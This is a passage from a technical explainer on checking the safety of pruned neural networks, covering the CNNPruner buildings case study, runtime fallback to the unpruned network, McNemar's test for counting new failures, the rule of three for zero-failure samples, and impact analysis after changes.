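A limit on a group's average has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If $u_g$ is 0.05, one image in a hundred can go from a near-certain right answer to a loss of 5, a probability of 0.7% for the right class, and the group can still be within the limit. For a group of 20 images, the estimate is also rough, because one failure changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

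### Changing the plan to protect buildings

In *CNNPruner*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a program that shows engineers what each filter responds to and lets them edit the list of filters to remove. One test case was a small network that sorts scenery photographs into six classes, including buildings, mountains and sea. They used general pruning, ranked the filters mainly by Taylor score and retrained the network after each cut. The unpruned network classified 86.1% of 3,000 test images correctly, and they wanted to keep accuracy above 85%.

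They met this target, but accuracy on buildings fell sharply in the last two rounds. In photographs of buildings that the network had started to misclassify, two of the filters due for removal picked out the buildings clearly, while two that the plan would have kept gave noisier responses. The researchers went back two rounds and removed the noisier pair instead. Because retraining involves chance, they then ran each plan ten times.

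| Average over ten runs | Original plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all classes | 85.18% | 85.30% |
| Accuracy, buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Buildings newly wrong | 35.1 | 20.2 |
| Buildings newly right | 12.1 | 17.8 |

Before these rounds, the network classified about 86.7% of buildings correctly, as calculated from the table. The changed plan prevented almost all of the loss at the same network size. Compared with the original plan, it got about 21 more photographs of buildings right but only about 4 more overall, so it got about 17 fewer right across the other five classes, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. That drop hardly matters for scenery, but for a network used in a car, the other classes might include cyclists.

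The figures for buildings may also be too favourable, because Li and colleagues chose which filters to swap by studying failures among the test images, then measured the improvement on the same images. Testing on new photographs would have been fairer. The researchers also recommend removing from the test set a confusing photograph that is labelled "buildings" but shows mostly street. Removing an image is reasonable when its label is wrong, but removing images only after a pruned network has failed on them would make pruning look safer than it is.

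### Keeping the original network available

A device can also run the pruned network most of the time and return to the original when a situation looks dangerous. *Back to the Future* (Abraham, Maity and colleagues, 2024) proposes reversible pruning at run time for autonomous systems. An earlier, related method, *Runtime Neural Pruning* (Lin and colleagues, 2017), keeps the whole network and trains a second program to choose which channels to skip in each layer for each image. It skips more channels on easy images.

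This saves the device time and energy, but not storage. If pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, the device can store the original network and a list of what to skip. If engineers retrain the pruned network, its weights change and the device must store both sets. Mangal (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Deep Learning*, stores the removed filters and their positions so that a small network can grow back into a large one. In the experiments, Mangal fine-tunes the rebuilt network, so it may not behave exactly like the original and needs its own safety tests.

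How much time the device saves depends on how often it falls back. NuWa's pruned transformer took 22 milliseconds per image on a small robot computer, compared with 45 for the original. If the device ran the pruned network on every image and then the original on one image in ten, the average would be

$$22+0.1\times45=26.5\text{ milliseconds.}$$

But each of those difficult images would take 67 milliseconds, 50% longer than running the original network alone. A vehicle that must react within a fixed time has to allow for that longer processing time.

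Deciding when to switch is harder. Mangal's network changes size according to the computing power available, and *DNNShifter* (Eccles, Rodgers and colleagues, 2024) swaps pruned versions as the condition of the system changes. Neither rule depends on how dangerous the situation is, so in heavy traffic a busy processor could push the device towards its smallest network when it most needs the largest.

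Switching to the original network only when the pruned one has low confidence would miss confident errors, such as a pedestrian labelled a car with 98% confidence. Houben and colleagues suggest using a detector of unfamiliar images to switch between expert networks, such as one for cities and one for motorways. But such detectors often miss unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones. Switching by location or weather would be cruder, but wouldn't depend on the pruned network's output.

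*Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) studies robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One of them, OpenVLA, fits into the memory of a Jetson Orin NX only after pruning. The paper's repair method, GLUESTICK, restores only the most important directions in the weights. Compared with pruned models without the repair, it reduced unsafe episodes by 89% when robots handled objects and by 100% when they navigated, close to the level of the original models. On a larger computer, the repair reduced the speedup from pruning from 1.83–1.89 times to 1.67–1.75 times. These models do much more than recognise objects, so the result suggests trying GLUESTICK on classifiers but doesn't show that it would work there.

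### Dangers that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on foresight. Weights and limits protect the groups that engineers have named and photographed, and a fallback helps only when its trigger activates. Houben and colleagues note that no realistic training set can be large enough to capture every situation. No score or limit will specifically cover a case that nobody anticipated, such as a person carrying a mattress.

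Comparing the two networks on unlabelled images can uncover some of these gaps. Engineers can run both on hours of recorded driving and look only at the images where their outputs differ, including those where the pruned network has become much more confident. They may find groups that belong on the list. This search can't reveal dangers missing from the recordings or mistakes both networks share.

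### Counting new failures and new successes

In the final check, engineers should compare the pruned network with the original on the same images, none of which were used for scoring, retraining or setting limits. For each critical group, they should count the images that only the original gets right (new failures) separately from those that only the pruned network gets right (new successes).

Li and colleagues report both counts for the last two rounds under their original plan. Both networks in this comparison had already lost filters, but the method is the same. Overall, there were 168 new failures and 159 new successes. The accuracies imply that the test set contained 437 photographs of buildings, which divide as follows:

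| | Right after the two rounds | Wrong after the two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 339 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 48 |

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the difference between the new failures, *b*, and the new successes, *c*. If pruning made no difference to accuracy, each changed image would be equally likely to be one or the other. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

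and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For all classes it is 9²/327, or 0.25, so the overall accuracy gives no sign of harm. For buildings it is 30²/50 = 18, which chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests. The researchers singled out buildings because that class had dropped, which makes a low result more likely, but correcting for six classes would still leave strong evidence.

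The test leaves out the 387 buildings that both networks got right or both got wrong, since those photographs can't show which network is better. This makes it more sensitive than comparing the two accuracies as if they came from different photographs. Here the difference is 4.2 standard errors when the results are paired by photograph and about 2.7 when they aren't.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that pruning is safe. Suppose the pruned network misses five wheelchair users whom the original network detected, and detects none whom the original missed. The exact version of the test gives a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold, but engineers should still investigate all five misses. Likewise, the 168 new failures in the overall comparison still matter, even though 159 improvements nearly balanced them.

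Engineers can train a second unpruned network from different random starting weights to see how many new failures occur without pruning. For out-of-task objects, they can count a new failure whenever the pruned network accepts an object that the original network rejected or named correctly.

### What no failures in 300 images means

Suppose a pruned network has no new failures on 300 images of a critical group. If the true rate of new failures is *p* and the images are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still give it at least 5% of the time satisfies

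$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This calculation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of about 1% for 300 images at 95% confidence. One new failure would raise the limit to 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 images without a new failure. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, they can only show that a class's rate is below about 6%, even if there are no new failures.

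Three hundred video frames of ten pedestrians are closer to ten independent observations than to 300, and ten observations without a failure only put an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. The images must also represent the conditions of use, or the limit applies to the wrong population. The limit doesn't apply to adversarial images, because an attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

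The limit covers only the failures that pruning adds. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) measures how likely simulated agents are to meet safety requirements before and after pruning. One agent avoided collisions only 68% of the time. Engineers therefore also need a limit on all failures. For a detector, they can weight each failure by how likely the object is to affect the vehicle.

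### A small network trained from scratch

Engineers should also compare the pruned network with a small one trained for the same task. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. HYDRA's pruned networks performed better than small ones under attack, but a narrower laser-scan detector outperformed two pruned ones.

For a fair comparison, the pruned network and the small network should use the same amount of time and memory on the actual device. They should also be trained on the same images, including any corrupted ones or examples of "none of these". Engineers should train several copies of each, then compare new failures group by group. The small network may be the better choice if it loses slightly more overall accuracy but misses fewer pedestrians. If it performs as well as the pruned network in every group and overall, the only possible benefit of pruning is a shorter training time.

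### Safety evidence after a change

When engineers change a tested part of a safety-critical system, they normally do an impact analysis. They list the requirements and test results the change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. Pruning makes this list long because classes share filters and retraining can change every remaining weight.

The analysis also has to cover the safeguards around the network. Houben and colleagues conclude that most safety methods address a single weakness, so a safety argument for a complex system will usually rely on several methods. Some safeguards may have settings based on the original network, such as the confidence at which a vehicle slows down or the threshold for rejecting unfamiliar objects. Engineers need to set these again and test them with the pruned network. They should run the tests on the exact file the device will use, since converting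 a network for a small processor can also change its outputs.

If the network fails the check and engineers prune again, they need fresh images for the next check. A network with a true new-failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no new failures in 300 images. If engineers test ten such networks with independent results, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.
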